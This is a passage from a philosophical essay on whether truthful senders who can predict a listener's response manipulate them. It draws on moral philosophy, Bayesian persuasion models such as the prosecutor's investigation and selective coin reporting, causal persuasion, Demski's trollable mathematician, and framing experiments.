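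Cohen, however, relies on perception rather than a sum of scores to determine which combinations of features count as manipulation. Two colleagues who disagree about the surgeon could go through the list to find which features they see differently. If they agreed on every feature and still disagreed about whether she had manipulated the patient, the theory would give them no way to settle it.

### A social lubricant

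In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that makes actions wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. Cohen also argues that it is not bad in itself, since it often works as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when arguments would not. For example, a host might ask a shy guest to help carry the plates so that she has something to do and someone to talk to.

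Cohen extends this to public life, arguing in *On Manipulation in Politics* (2025) that some manipulation would remain even in a realistic political utopia, partly because people sometimes need a push before they take in the information that could persuade them rationally.

An obvious objection is that operating people like machines is disrespectful. Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators are interested in reasons only as "causal levers", and many philosophers agree with Kant that we should not treat people as mere things. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), Cohen replies that we can manipulate people without disrespectfully treating them as objects, and that politeness and respect for privacy often depend on manipulation. Someone who notices that a colleague has been crying and steers the lunch conversation away from the subject is being considerate.

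These examples are persuasive, but they support Cohen's conclusion only if they are examples of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more broadly we define manipulation, the less plausible it is to presume that it is wrong. Someone who wouldn't call the host manipulative could agree with Cohen about every case and still say that manipulation is usually wrong, and to that extent they disagree about what the word "manipulation" means.

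The argument that no single wrong is present in every case is also weaker than it looks. Fevers have no single cause and sometimes help the patient, but a doctor who finds a fever still has a reason to look for its cause. Similarly, if a seller has worked out exactly what will get a customer to sign, that may be a good reason to look more closely at what the seller said.

### Does the sender take away the receiver's choice?

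According to the argument for the prediction claim, a sender who can predict the receiver's response chooses it "for them". This suggests that the receiver loses some autonomy, or control over their own life. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she gives two reasons.

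The first argument is that manipulators do not take away their victims' ability to choose, and usually depend on it. The seller needs the buyer to think about the car and decide to buy it. This counts against the words "for them", because a sender who predicts the receiver's choice still leaves the receiver to make it.

Buss's second reason is that people who govern their own lives would not reject all manipulation if they thought about it. She thinks manipulation is often benign and sometimes valuable, and her main example is romantic love. Most people who have just started dating reveal their worst habits slowly, and few would want a complete list of the other person's.

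One could reply to her first point that a person can keep the ability to choose and still lose control in another way. The trusting buyer wanted a reliable car, reasoned as well as she usually does and bought an unreliable one. The seller left the buyer's values alone but made it harder for her to act on them successfully. One could reply to the second point that if people would welcome the manipulation involved in courtship, perhaps that kind isn't wrong.

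Both replies are reasonable, but neither supports the claim that informing someone is manipulation if you can predict their response. If false beliefs reduce people's control over their lives, true ones often increase it, even when the person informing them can easily predict the effect. The pupil who learns how stones fall is better able to do what she wants with them.

The encyclopedia also describes a case in which manipulation seems to support someone's autonomy. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would approve but still think it would have been better to help her in some other way. One explanation is that the friend briefly reduces the woman's control to protect it in the long run. Another is that the manipulation is still objectionable, but for some reason other than a loss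 of autonomy.

### Which right does the sender infringe?

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. On her "Reductive View", which Parmer (2024) quotes and criticises in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, it is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. Similarly, someone who shouts under a bedroom window at three in the morning wrongs anyone trying to sleep there, but we don't need a special right against shouting to explain why.

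Gibert's argument relies on cases where one person makes another reason worse without seeming to wrong them. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so the ties will seem cheap afterwards. A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing it safe so he will take foolish risks. If manipulation were wrong because it damages reasoning, there would be something wrong with all of these, and Gibert thinks there isn't.

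Parmer replies that people do argue about whether such tactics are acceptable, especially in court. Even where they are acceptable, this may be because the players or lawyers are in a competition whose conventions allow such tactics. That seems right about the taunt, which may be fair on a basketball court but would be wrong to use on a cautious colleague to make him drive home faster.

Gibert discusses a case in which Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue would not be interested in him. Gibert suggests that this infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, so she can produce a new one whenever she needs it. This is a little unfair, because people need a right not to be misled anyway to explain what is wrong with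 fraud. The objection would be more serious if each new example required another right.

Parmer also argues that people often complain of being manipulated, and that Gibert owes an explanation of why they would so often misidentify the real wrong. Perhaps they are being brief, as when they complain about shouting. Renzo, another of Gibert's critics, thinks manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong, because it turns people's ability to act for reasons against them.

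If Gibert is right, we can use the prediction claim to condemn a truthful sender only if we can name a right that the sender infringes. The trusting buyer, like Tom, can appeal to a right not to be misled. The patient may have a right to the information she needs to give proper consent. If so, a surgeon who hides the risk of a serious complication wrongs her even if she would have agreed to the operation anyway.

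A third candidate is privacy, which concerns how the sender learned to predict the response. Sunstein begins his 2025 book on manipulation with several examples, including Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained personal data on about 87 million Facebook users and believed it could use their psychological profiles to influence how they voted. Even if it had sent only true messages, the users could still have complained about how it learned what would influence them.

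None of these rights gives the pupil grounds for complaint, since she learned something true from a teacher who knew her well. A right not to be predictable would, but people who live together could hardly avoid infringing it.

### The terms of a relationship

Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because the manipulator violates the terms of their relationship with the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those terms vary with the kind of relationship. This would explain why three people who all choose which facts to share based on the response they expect can deserve different verdicts.

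A patient relies on a doctor for help in deciding, and often has no other source of advice. The doctor may choose the facts that will help the patient understand, and may recommend a treatment, but may not leave out a serious risk to get consent. An opponent in a public debate may leave out everything that favours the other side, because the other speaker is there to supply it. Customers know that an advertiser has no duty to praise a rival's product, but they expect the advertised price to be roughly what they will pay. One of Sunstein's examples is a beach hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" without mentioning another $90 in compulsory fees.

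The terms can depend on small details such as who began the conversation. Cohen uses a pair of cases against one attempt to define manipulation. In both, David truthfully tells Dina that a party will be full of people who could help her career, because he hopes she will bring her friend, whom he wants to date. In the first case, Dina has asked him whether she should go, and Cohen thinks his answer does not manipulate her. In the second, David approaches her, knowing that she is interested in him and may take his suggestion as a sign that he likes her too. Cohen thinks this does manipulate her, although David gives her the same facts from the same motive.

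Greenspan's view fits these verdicts well. Someone who asks for advice mainly wants it to be good and may not care what else the adviser hopes for, but someone who gets an unexpected invitation from a person she likes has more reason to care why he is inviting her.

However, the terms of a relationship can be unjust. Greenspan notes that people often recommend manipulation to women who cannot pursue their ends openly. Suppose a husband controls all the money, and both families expect his wife to tell him about every expense. She mentions the cost of their son's school but keeps quiet about their daughter's until it is too late for him to refuse. She has broken the terms of the marriage as everyone around her understands them, but it is far from obvious that she has done anything wrong.

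Accepted terms can also be too permissive. If every used-car seller concealed faults, buyers would learn to expect it, and concealment would no longer break the terms. Buyers could still reasonably want better terms. Greenspan's view therefore works best alongside an account of which terms are fair.

### A legal right against manipulation

Cass Sunstein thinks governments can act before anyone settles these questions. His 2025 book proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that a precise definition could capture the ordinary concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate.

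Sunstein does not think manipulation is harmless. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why it is wrong: it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, and it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake. But Sunstein wants to define manipulation before judging it, and allows that a manipulative act might be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious risk to the patient's health.

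The beach hotel example shows why a rough definition may be enough. A legislature can require hotels to advertise the full price without having a theory of manipulation. In another of Sunstein's examples, a father tries to get his adult child to visit by saying that he raised them for years, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. Philosophers can argue about whether this is manipulation, but hardly anyone would want a court to decide. A legal right can leave out such cases, which a definition of the ordinary concept would have to cover.

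Any workable legal definition of manipulation would also have to exclude most of the cases the prediction claim covers. Councils put up signs warning of thin ice because they can reliably predict that most people will then stay off it. A law against informing people whenever their response is predictable would forbid those signs.

None of this shows which predicted influences are wrong. If everyone used "manipulation" as biologists do, the trusting buyer could no longer object just by saying that the seller manipulated her, because the teacher manipulated the pupil too. She would have to say that he misled her or broke the terms on which they were dealing. He would answer that everything he told her was true and that she could have asked for more. To reply, she would need to say what he was trying to do, what he hid, or what a fair description would have led her to believe, and the earlier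 accounts disagree about these matters. She would also have to explain how true statements can mislead someone, which depends partly on what a careful buyer would have concluded from the seller's silence about the brakes.

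## What a truthful sender can make a rational receiver believe

A buyer who reasons well might seem to have little to fear from a seller who tells only the truth. She gives each fact the weight it deserves and notices what he leaves out, so she reaches the conclusion the evidence supports, even if he can predict it. If so, truthful senders can manipulate only people who make mistakes, even when they can predict how everyone else will respond.

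Mathematical work on persuasion can test this idea, because it describes an ideal listener exactly. A Bayesian receiver is one who revises her beliefs as probability theory requires. Her prior is the probability she gives to a hypothesis before a message, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayes's rule connects the two, and is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

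The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the message if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a vet thinks there is a 50% chance that a dog has an infection, and her test is right 80% of the time for both infected and healthy dogs. A positive result is four times as likely from an infected dog as from a healthy one, so it raises her odds of infection from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A negative result lowers the probability to 20%.

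### Predicting which way a belief will move

Before running the test, the vet thinks the two results are equally likely, so her expected posterior is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as her prior. The reflection principle requires this equality for every Bayesian and every test.

If a specialist has already told the dog's owner that the dog is infected, he expects a positive result 80% of the time, so he expects the vet's posterior to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. He can predict that her confidence will probably rise, although she can't. Hart and Rinott (2020) prove in *Posterior Probabilities* that anyone who knows only that a hypothesis is true will expect a Bayesian's confidence in it to rise, unless the test is uninformative about it. Few people seem to know this, and none of the colleagues Hart and Rinott asked did.

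A predictable shift in someone's beliefs is not a sign of abuse, because accurate evidence for a true hypothesis produces one. The owner may even suggest the test because he expects it to persuade the vet that he is right. On the purpose reading this is manipulation, since he chose what she would learn for its predicted effect on her, but she seems to have no grounds for complaint.

The same is true when neither side knows the answer. Suppose one gardener thinks it 80% likely that a tree is diseased, another thinks it 30% likely, and they can use a test as accurate as the vet's. The first expects the test to raise the second's estimate from 30% to about 46% on average, while the second expects it to lower the first's from 80% to about 67%. According to *Information Validates the Prior* (2020), this pattern holds generally under certain conditions, and better tests strengthen it. Each gardener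 could therefore recommend the test in the hope of winning the argument and still be giving good advice.

However, a sender who knows more than just that a hypothesis is true may expect evidence to lower the receiver's confidence in it. Hart and Rinott give an example with three possibilities, which might be that a car is faulty, sound with a new engine, or sound with an old one. A buyer thinks these equally likely, so she is 67% confident that the car is sound. A test drive goes smoothly three times in eight if the car is faulty, three times in four if it is sound with a new engine, and half the time if it is sound with an old one. A smooth drive would raise her confidence to 77%, and a rough one would lower it to 55%. A seller who knows only that the car is sound expects her confidence to average 68.5% after the drive. If he also knows that the engine is old, he expects an average of 65.7%,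 slightly below her original 67%.

An honest test drive can therefore be expected to lead a perfect reasoner slightly away from the truth. The error can be larger in a single case. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) describes scientists whose experiment gives them correct information but raises their confidence in a false proposition from 75% to 86%. This can happen even to a receiver who makes the best use of the evidence they have, because true evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion.

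### The prosecutor's investigation

A sender who can choose what to investigate has more power than one who, like the dog's owner, did not design the test. This is true even if the receiver knows exactly what the sender is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to question and which forensic tests to run.

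If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with an investigation that flags all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. The results for every hundred defendants are as follows.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | 40 |

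A flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor planned the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. Knowing this doesn't help her, because the probability is still 50%.

On average, the judge still puts the probability of guilt at her prior, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor has only changed how her beliefs are spread around that average. She is certain that the people she acquits are innocent, which is more certainty than she needs, and she is only just willing to convict the others. This helps him because her verdict switches from acquittal to conviction at 50%. If she instead set sentences in proportion to the probability of guilt, no investigation could increase the average sentence.

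Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a receiver who understands that the sender chose the information "with the intent of manipulating her action", though they don't seem to mean this as a moral criticism. On the purpose view it would be a moral criticism, because the prosecutor chose the investigation only to get convictions. But he hides nothing, and the judge doesn't make the kind of mistake that Noggle's and Renzo's accounts of manipulation require. She is also no worse off. With no investigation she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants, and with this one she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, also 70 in total.

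The people with a serious complaint are the 30 innocent defendants the judge convicts. They can say that a prosecutor ought to look for the truth and that this one took care not to find it. This complaint about how he did his job would be just as strong if he had no idea how the judge would respond. It seems better to say he wronged the defendants than that he manipulated the judge.

The prosecutor's power does come from prediction. Robertson extends the example to a judge who dislikes convicting an innocent person more than she values a just verdict, and notes how important it is that the prosecutor know her preferences precisely. If she dislikes it twice as much as she values a just verdict, she will convict only if guilt is at least 75% likely, and the prosecutor's best investigation flags 10 innocent people instead of 30. If he misjudges her and flags 30, she acquits everyone.

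However, a prosecutor who wanted the judge to be right could predict her response to every result just as well, and he would choose the investigation that always reveals the truth. The two prosecutors differ in what they use their predictions for. The judge can also benefit from a prosecutor's predictions. If she could commit to convicting only when guilt was at least 90% likely, a prosecutor who wanted convictions would flag only three innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, and she would be right in 97 of 100 cases. Courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt do something similar.

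### Reporting only the heads

The prosecutor has to report whatever he finds, but most senders can withhold some of what they find. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time, and a receiver thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Her friend tosses it 20 times, gets ten heads and ten tails, and tells her only about the heads.

Each head is 1.5 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one (0.75 / 0.5). Ten heads multiply the odds of bias by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a receiver who considers only these tosses becomes about 98% sure that the coin is biased. Each tail is half as likely from the biased coin, so ten tails would divide the odds by 1,024. Her friend has said nothing false, but with the full record she would put the chance of bias at about 5%.

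The receiver calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that her friend would have mentioned tails as well. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a LessWrong post about selective reporting, shows how much such assumptions matter. In its example, a coin lands on one side two thirds of the time, but nobody knows which side. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If the reporter would have told you about those three tosses however they landed, you should be 89% sure that the coin favours heads. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and you should be only 6% sure that it favours heads.

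A Bayesian who knows a reporter's rule for choosing what to report is never misled by it, but one who is mistaken about the rule can end up believing almost anything. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about a hundred tails in ten thousand tosses, enough for a reporter to convince a trusting audience that it favours tails by choosing which tosses to report. In the post's view, blatant cherry-picking is therefore better than the subtle kind, because people can correct for a filter they know about, as the wary buyer does with the used-car seller's list.

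She may need to know more than the filter, though. Suppose the friend says only that he got ten heads, and the receiver knows that he never mentions tails but thinks he is equally likely to have tossed the coin 12 times or 20 times. Ten heads out of 12 would be strong evidence of bias, and ten out of 20 would be evidence against it. Because she can't tell how much her friend left out, correct reasoning leaves her about 56% sure that the coin is biased, whereas the full record would leave her only 5% sure.

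A similar problem can arise with a person's own memories. Leung (2026), in *Memory Manipulation*, models a persuader who influences which experiences people recall, for instance by getting voters to think of bad experiences with immigration rather than good ones. The voters know how this affects their recall and correct for it, so the persuader can't change their beliefs on average. The tactic backfires with voters who have few memories, because if nothing bad comes to mind despite the prompting, they conclude that there was probably little to remember. But people don't know how many memories they have failed to recall, and those with a great many memories can become almost certain of something false.

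### Silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed a simple defence against selective disclosure, which is to treat silence as bad news. Suppose there are equal numbers of used cars worth £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £10,000, and every seller has a certificate that proves what his car is worth. If buyers paid the average of £5,500 for any car whose seller didn't show a certificate, everyone with a car worth £6,000 or more would show one. The remaining cars would then be worth £3,000 on average, so the sellers of the £4,000 and £5,000 cars would show their certificates too. This continues until only the sellers of the worst cars stay silent, so a buyer who assumes the worst about a silent seller is right.

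The seller of a £6,000 car shows the certificate because he can predict what a sceptical buyer will infer from his silence. If he couldn't, he might keep quiet. So when a receiver reasons well about silence, a sender who can predict her response may have to tell her everything, and the prediction claim implies that he manipulates her by doing so.

One weakness of the defence is that it assumes the buyer knows the seller has something to disclose. Suppose 70% of gearboxes are sound, but only half of sellers have had theirs inspected, and those with good results always show them while those with bad results say nothing. Out of a hundred sellers, 35 show a good report and 65 stay silent, of whom 15 are hiding a fault and 50 haven't had an inspection. Of those 50, 35 have sound gearboxes, so the buyer should lower her confidence in a silent seller's gearbox from 70% to 35 in 65, or about 54%.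 A seller who knows his gearbox is failing still does much better by keeping quiet than by telling her. Honest sellers who don't know the condition of their gearboxes are worse off, because the buyer can't distinguish them from the ones hiding a fault.

The defence also fails if sellers have no affordable way to prove what they say, because even the owner of a good car may then be unable to show that it's good. It fails too if the buyer can't tell which way the seller wants to push her. A museum guide who doesn't mention what the museum paid for a painting might think the price embarrassingly high or embarrassingly low. Finally, it fails if the buyer doesn't notice that something has been left out, as when the seller doesn't mention the timing belt and she has never heard of one.

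Real people may also be too trusting even when the defence would work. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. An article on the economic policy site VoxEU therefore recommends that governments help customers understand what silence means.

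The experimenters also asked senders how they expected receivers to act. Senders' expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. This is probably the closest this research comes to supporting the prediction claim, since senders who could foresee receivers' trust seem to have taken advantage of it. But they did so by withholding bad news. A sender who made the same prediction and disclosed the bad news would have used the prediction to correct the receiver's mistake.

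### True information that leads to a worse choice

Selectively reporting coin tosses misleads people about the coin. A sender can also leave someone worse off by giving her information that makes her beliefs more accurate. One reader gave an example in reply to Armstrong's argument that manipulation cannot be defined without human values. The example has two options with uncertain rewards, such as two lakes where a woman could fish.

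| | Near lake | Far lake |
|---|---|---|
| Fish per hour that she expects | 1 | 2 |
| Fish per hour that she would really catch | ½ | ⅔ |
| What she expects after seeing the far lake's records | 1 | about ⅔ |

She overestimates both lakes but is right that the far one is better, so she plans to go there. Someone then shows her years of accurate, representative catch records for the far lake, and she correctly lowers her estimate for it to about two thirds of a fish per hour. She now falsely believes that the near lake is better, but only because she still overestimates it, and she goes there instead. The commenter thought that causing this on purpose should count as manipulation.

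Good reasoning protects her only partly. If she suspected that her optimism about the two lakes had a common cause, such as a boastful uncle, bad news about one should also make her less hopeful about the other. If she had separate reasons for each estimate, she did nothing wrong. Before seeing the records, she was right to want them, since they might have shown that the far lake was worse than the near one. She could not have expected to lose by looking, but someone who knew the truth about both lakes could expect her to. The vet and the dog's owner differed in a similar way, except that here the person who knows more foresees harm.

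The damage may not last, because she will probably change her mind after a few poor mornings at the near lake. People can't learn from experience this way when they make a choice only once, such as which house to buy.

Showing her the near lake's records too would have prevented the mistake. A malicious sender who leaves them out and a helpful one who includes them can both predict her choice. A park ranger who has records only for the far lake, and doesn't know how many fish are in the near one, might also predict her choice correctly. He would do her the same harm as the malicious sender, but hardly anyone would say he had manipulated her. Tarsney's definition would still count his leaflet as manipulative if the near lake's records were publicly available, because it depends on effects and not on intentions.

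### Real variables and false causes

A sender can also mislead people about why things happen by choosing which real facts to mention. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, give the example of an employee wondering whether a business degree would raise her pay. People with MBAs earn more, but in the example the degree doesn't raise their pay. Instead, able and sociable people are more likely both to take MBAs and to earn well. Experience also raises pay, but is unrelated to who takes an MBA.

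The employee is careful enough to suspect that people may take MBAs because they already earn a lot. The business school wants her to rule this out, so it points out that experience raises earnings. She checks the figures and finds that people with MBAs are no more experienced than anyone else. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, experienced people would be more likely to have one because they earn more, so she gives up that explanation.

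She also finds that experience and MBAs are correlated among people on the same salary, because someone who earns a lot with little experience probably has another advantage, such as ability, and people with that advantage often have MBAs. But she hasn't thought of ability. The only causal explanation using just degrees, pay and experience that fits all these figures is that degrees and experience both raise pay. The school has persuaded her of something false by telling her about one real and relevant variable.

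Her employer, who would have to pay for the degree, then tries to correct her by explaining that able people are more likely both to take MBAs and to earn well. This is true but not enough, because MBAs and pay are still correlated among equally able people, since social skills also affect both. To convince her that the degree has no effect, he has to identify every common cause of MBAs and high pay, and in real life there might be dozens. Burkovskaya and Starkov conclude that it is often much easier to convince someone of a causal link than to talk them out of one, even when the link doesn't exist.

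They also find a limit to this kind of deception. They call a receiver "sophisticated" if she accepts a causal claim only when the data rule out every other story about the variables she has heard of. Whichever real variables the sender chooses, he can't persuade her that an effect is the cause. If high wages lead workers to form unions, for example, a union can't convince her that unions lead to high wages. A naive receiver, who accepts any story that fits the data, is easier to fool. Even if he starts with a correct view about unions and wages, the sender can point out a real mistake in something else he believes, then offer a new account that corrects the mistake but reverses cause and effect between unions and wages.

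Even the sophisticated receiver ignores the possibility that something she has never heard of affects both variables. A more cautious employee would conclude that high pay doesn't lead to MBAs, but that some unmentioned advantage might lead to both. She would be harder to deceive and also harder to convince of real causes.

The school and the employer may be equally good at predicting what she will conclude from each new variable. The school uses its predictions to find the variable that will mislead her. The employer can predict that she will still be mistaken if he stops after mentioning ability, which gives him a reason to tell her more. If he knows this and stops anyway because he is bored with the subject, he leaves her with a false belief that he didn't cause. That may be unhelpful, but it is not obviously manipulation.

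### Choosing which proofs to show

For the receivers discussed so far, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Ten heads followed by ten tails multiply the odds by the same amount as ten tails followed by ten heads. But this assumes that people immediately see everything that follows from what they know, which nobody does. A mathematician may know the axioms of arithmetic and still be unsure whether some statement follows from them. A sender can exploit her uncertainty by choosing which proofs to show her.

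Abram Demski studied this problem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Suppose a mathematician is 80% sure of some statement A. She gives 30% to A and another statement B both being true, 50% to A being true and B false, and 20% to A being false. Someone then proves to her that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, leaving 30% for A and 20% against it, so she is now only 60% sure of A. Something similar happens with the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof relies on an assumption called the axiom of choice, and some people trust the axiom less after learning of the paradox.

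The sender can repeat this with other statements, and each new proof at least halves the mathematician's odds on A. Demski proves that a suitable B is always available if she works out her probabilities by some definite procedure, as a computer would. If there were no such B, her probabilities would correctly sort every provable statement from every disprovable one, and logicians have shown that no procedure can do that. The sender can also raise her odds again by proving that surprising things follow from A being false. Until somebody proves or disproves A, he can raise and lower her confidence as often as he likes without telling her anything untrue.

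The proofs that do this give no reason to favor A over its negation. Every B that the sender uses is itself provable, and a provable statement follows from anything, so B follows from A being false just as surely as it follows from A. One reader of the post noticed that if the mathematician always saw both proofs together, her confidence might stay within a certain range. Like the friend with the coin, the sender changes her confidence by showing her only one side.

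In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski argues that the mathematician can't protect herself by learning to predict the sender. He can use a simple list that eventually includes every theorem to drive down any such mathematician's confidence in a statement that can never be proved or disproved. Even if she has far more computing power than he does and knows how he makes the list, she can't anticipate all its theorems well enough to stop her confidence from falling. He can use the same list on every mathematician of this kind without knowing anything about them. Predicting someone's response is not enough to make an honest report manipulative, and this example shows that a sender can sometimes steer someone with the truth without predicting their response.

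Sam Eisenstat later found a way for the mathematician to defend herself, which Demski explains in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. She treats the statements that people prove to her as if they were drawn at random, and every statement that doesn't plainly contradict the earlier ones has at least some small, fixed chance of being drawn next. If that chance is at least 5% for A, her confidence in A can't fall below 5%, however many awkward consequences the sender proves. The chance of drawing "not A" similarly limits how confident in A she can become. Her beliefs also settle in the long run, and where they settle depends on which statements she eventually sees proved, not on the order of the proofs.

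This protection is weak for most statements. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the explanation from 2018, pointed out that only a limited number of statements can have a 5% chance of coming up next. For almost all the others, the limits are so close to 0% and 100% that a sender can still move her confidence nearly as far as he likes before it settles. Her beliefs would eventually stop depending on the order of the proofs, but that won't help her much if she has to make a decision next week.

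She also never realises that anyone is choosing the proofs. However one-sided they become, she keeps treating them as randomly drawn. A used-car buyer who reasoned this way would be consistent, but after hearing forty good things in a row about a car, she would not wonder why the seller had never mentioned the brakes.

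## What experiments show about wording, facts and predicted responses

A perfect reasoner who hears that 90% of patients survive an operation knows that 10% die. Hearing the death rate instead would change her mind only if she could learn something from the surgeon's choice of figure. Ordinary people often respond differently to the two figures. For the prediction claim, it matters how well a sender can predict a particular person's response and whether responding to wording is a mistake.

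### Lives saved and lives lost

In a classroom questionnaire reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students took the certain option.

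Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives a formula from a later version of their theory, in which the value of a gain is its size raised to the power 0.88. Saving 200 people then has a value of about 106, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option looks better. Losses follow the same curve. A certain loss of 400 people weighs about 195 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 about 186, so now the gamble looks less bad. (This leaves out the theory's adjustments to the probabilities.)

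The surgeon's two figures come from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982). In this experiment, 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. Others read that 10, 32 and 66 have died by those points. With radiation, nobody dies during treatment, but only 22 in 100 are alive after five years.

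In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of 247 people chose radiation over surgery when told how many patients survived each treatment, and 44% of 336 did when told how many died. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. If hearing about deaths instead of survivors moved nobody from radiation to surgery, then out of 100 people, 56 would choose surgery with either wording, 18 would choose radiation with either, and 26 would change with the wording. A surgeon who knows this can predict how her wording will affect a hundred patients, though the patient in front of her will probably choose the same treatment either way.

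Part of this result may come from readers misunderstanding the death figures. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, noticed that the deaths are running totals, so the 32 people who have died after a year include the 10 who died around the time of the operation. Some readers add the numbers and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, 81% chose surgery after reading about survivors and only 20% after reading about deaths. They then gave 90 other students a clearer version, in which 10 patients die during treatment, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years. The difference almost vanished, with 73% choosing surgery after reading about survivors and 71% after reading about deaths.

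With only 45 people reading each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The misunderstanding also doesn't explain the simpler case of a surgeon who says only "10% die", since the patient then has nothing to add up. But it shows how an accurate table can cause a false belief. In a further experiment with 430 people, 52% of those who read the running totals said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who read clearer versions. A surgeon who preferred radiation and used running totals because patients misread them would be deceiving patients with correct figures.

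The effect in the disease problem has replicated well, although it is usually smaller than it was in 1981. Kühberger reports that a 1999 analysis of more than 40 similar studies found a gap of 22 percentage points, and that Im and Chen (2022) found a clear effect among over 100,000 people in 49 countries. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested 1,697 American adults on four scenarios, involving a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows the percentage of choices for the certain option.

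| | Worded as gains | Worded as losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| More than 40 studies, pooled in 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| American adults, 2026, usual wording | 76% | 53% | 24 points |
| American adults, 2026, full descriptions | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

The wording reversed the majority's choice in 1981. In 2026 it shifted about a quarter of the choices, but most people preferred the certain option in both versions.

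It's less clear how much of this applies to the surgeon. Her patient hears one fact described favourably or unfavourably, rather than choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. Psychologists call this attribute framing, as when minced beef is labelled 80% lean or 20% fat. Kühberger considers the evidence for it positive but more limited. The one meta-analysis Kühberger knew of, by Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021), was about food. Favourable wording greatly improved people's attitudes (by 0.82 standard deviations) but hardly affected what they intended to do (0.05). If the same is true of operations, the survival figure may calm a patient more than it changes her decision.

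### Half full and half empty

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people are being inconsistent when their choice changes with the wording. They compared it to looking at two mountains. Which one looks taller may depend on where you stand, but a sensible observer wouldn't conclude that their heights had changed.

McKenzie and Nelson (2003) and Sher and McKenzie (2006) offered the more flattering explanation that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice of wording. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, illustrate the idea with a 500 ml glass that now contains 250 ml. If people choose words according to how things have changed, they should call the glass "half full" more often when it started out empty than when it started out full. Honda and colleagues report that both earlier studies found this. Listeners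 seem to notice the pattern. According to *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* (2009), a thesis on how readers draw such inferences, Sher and McKenzie found that people could work out how much a glass used to contain from how someone described it now.

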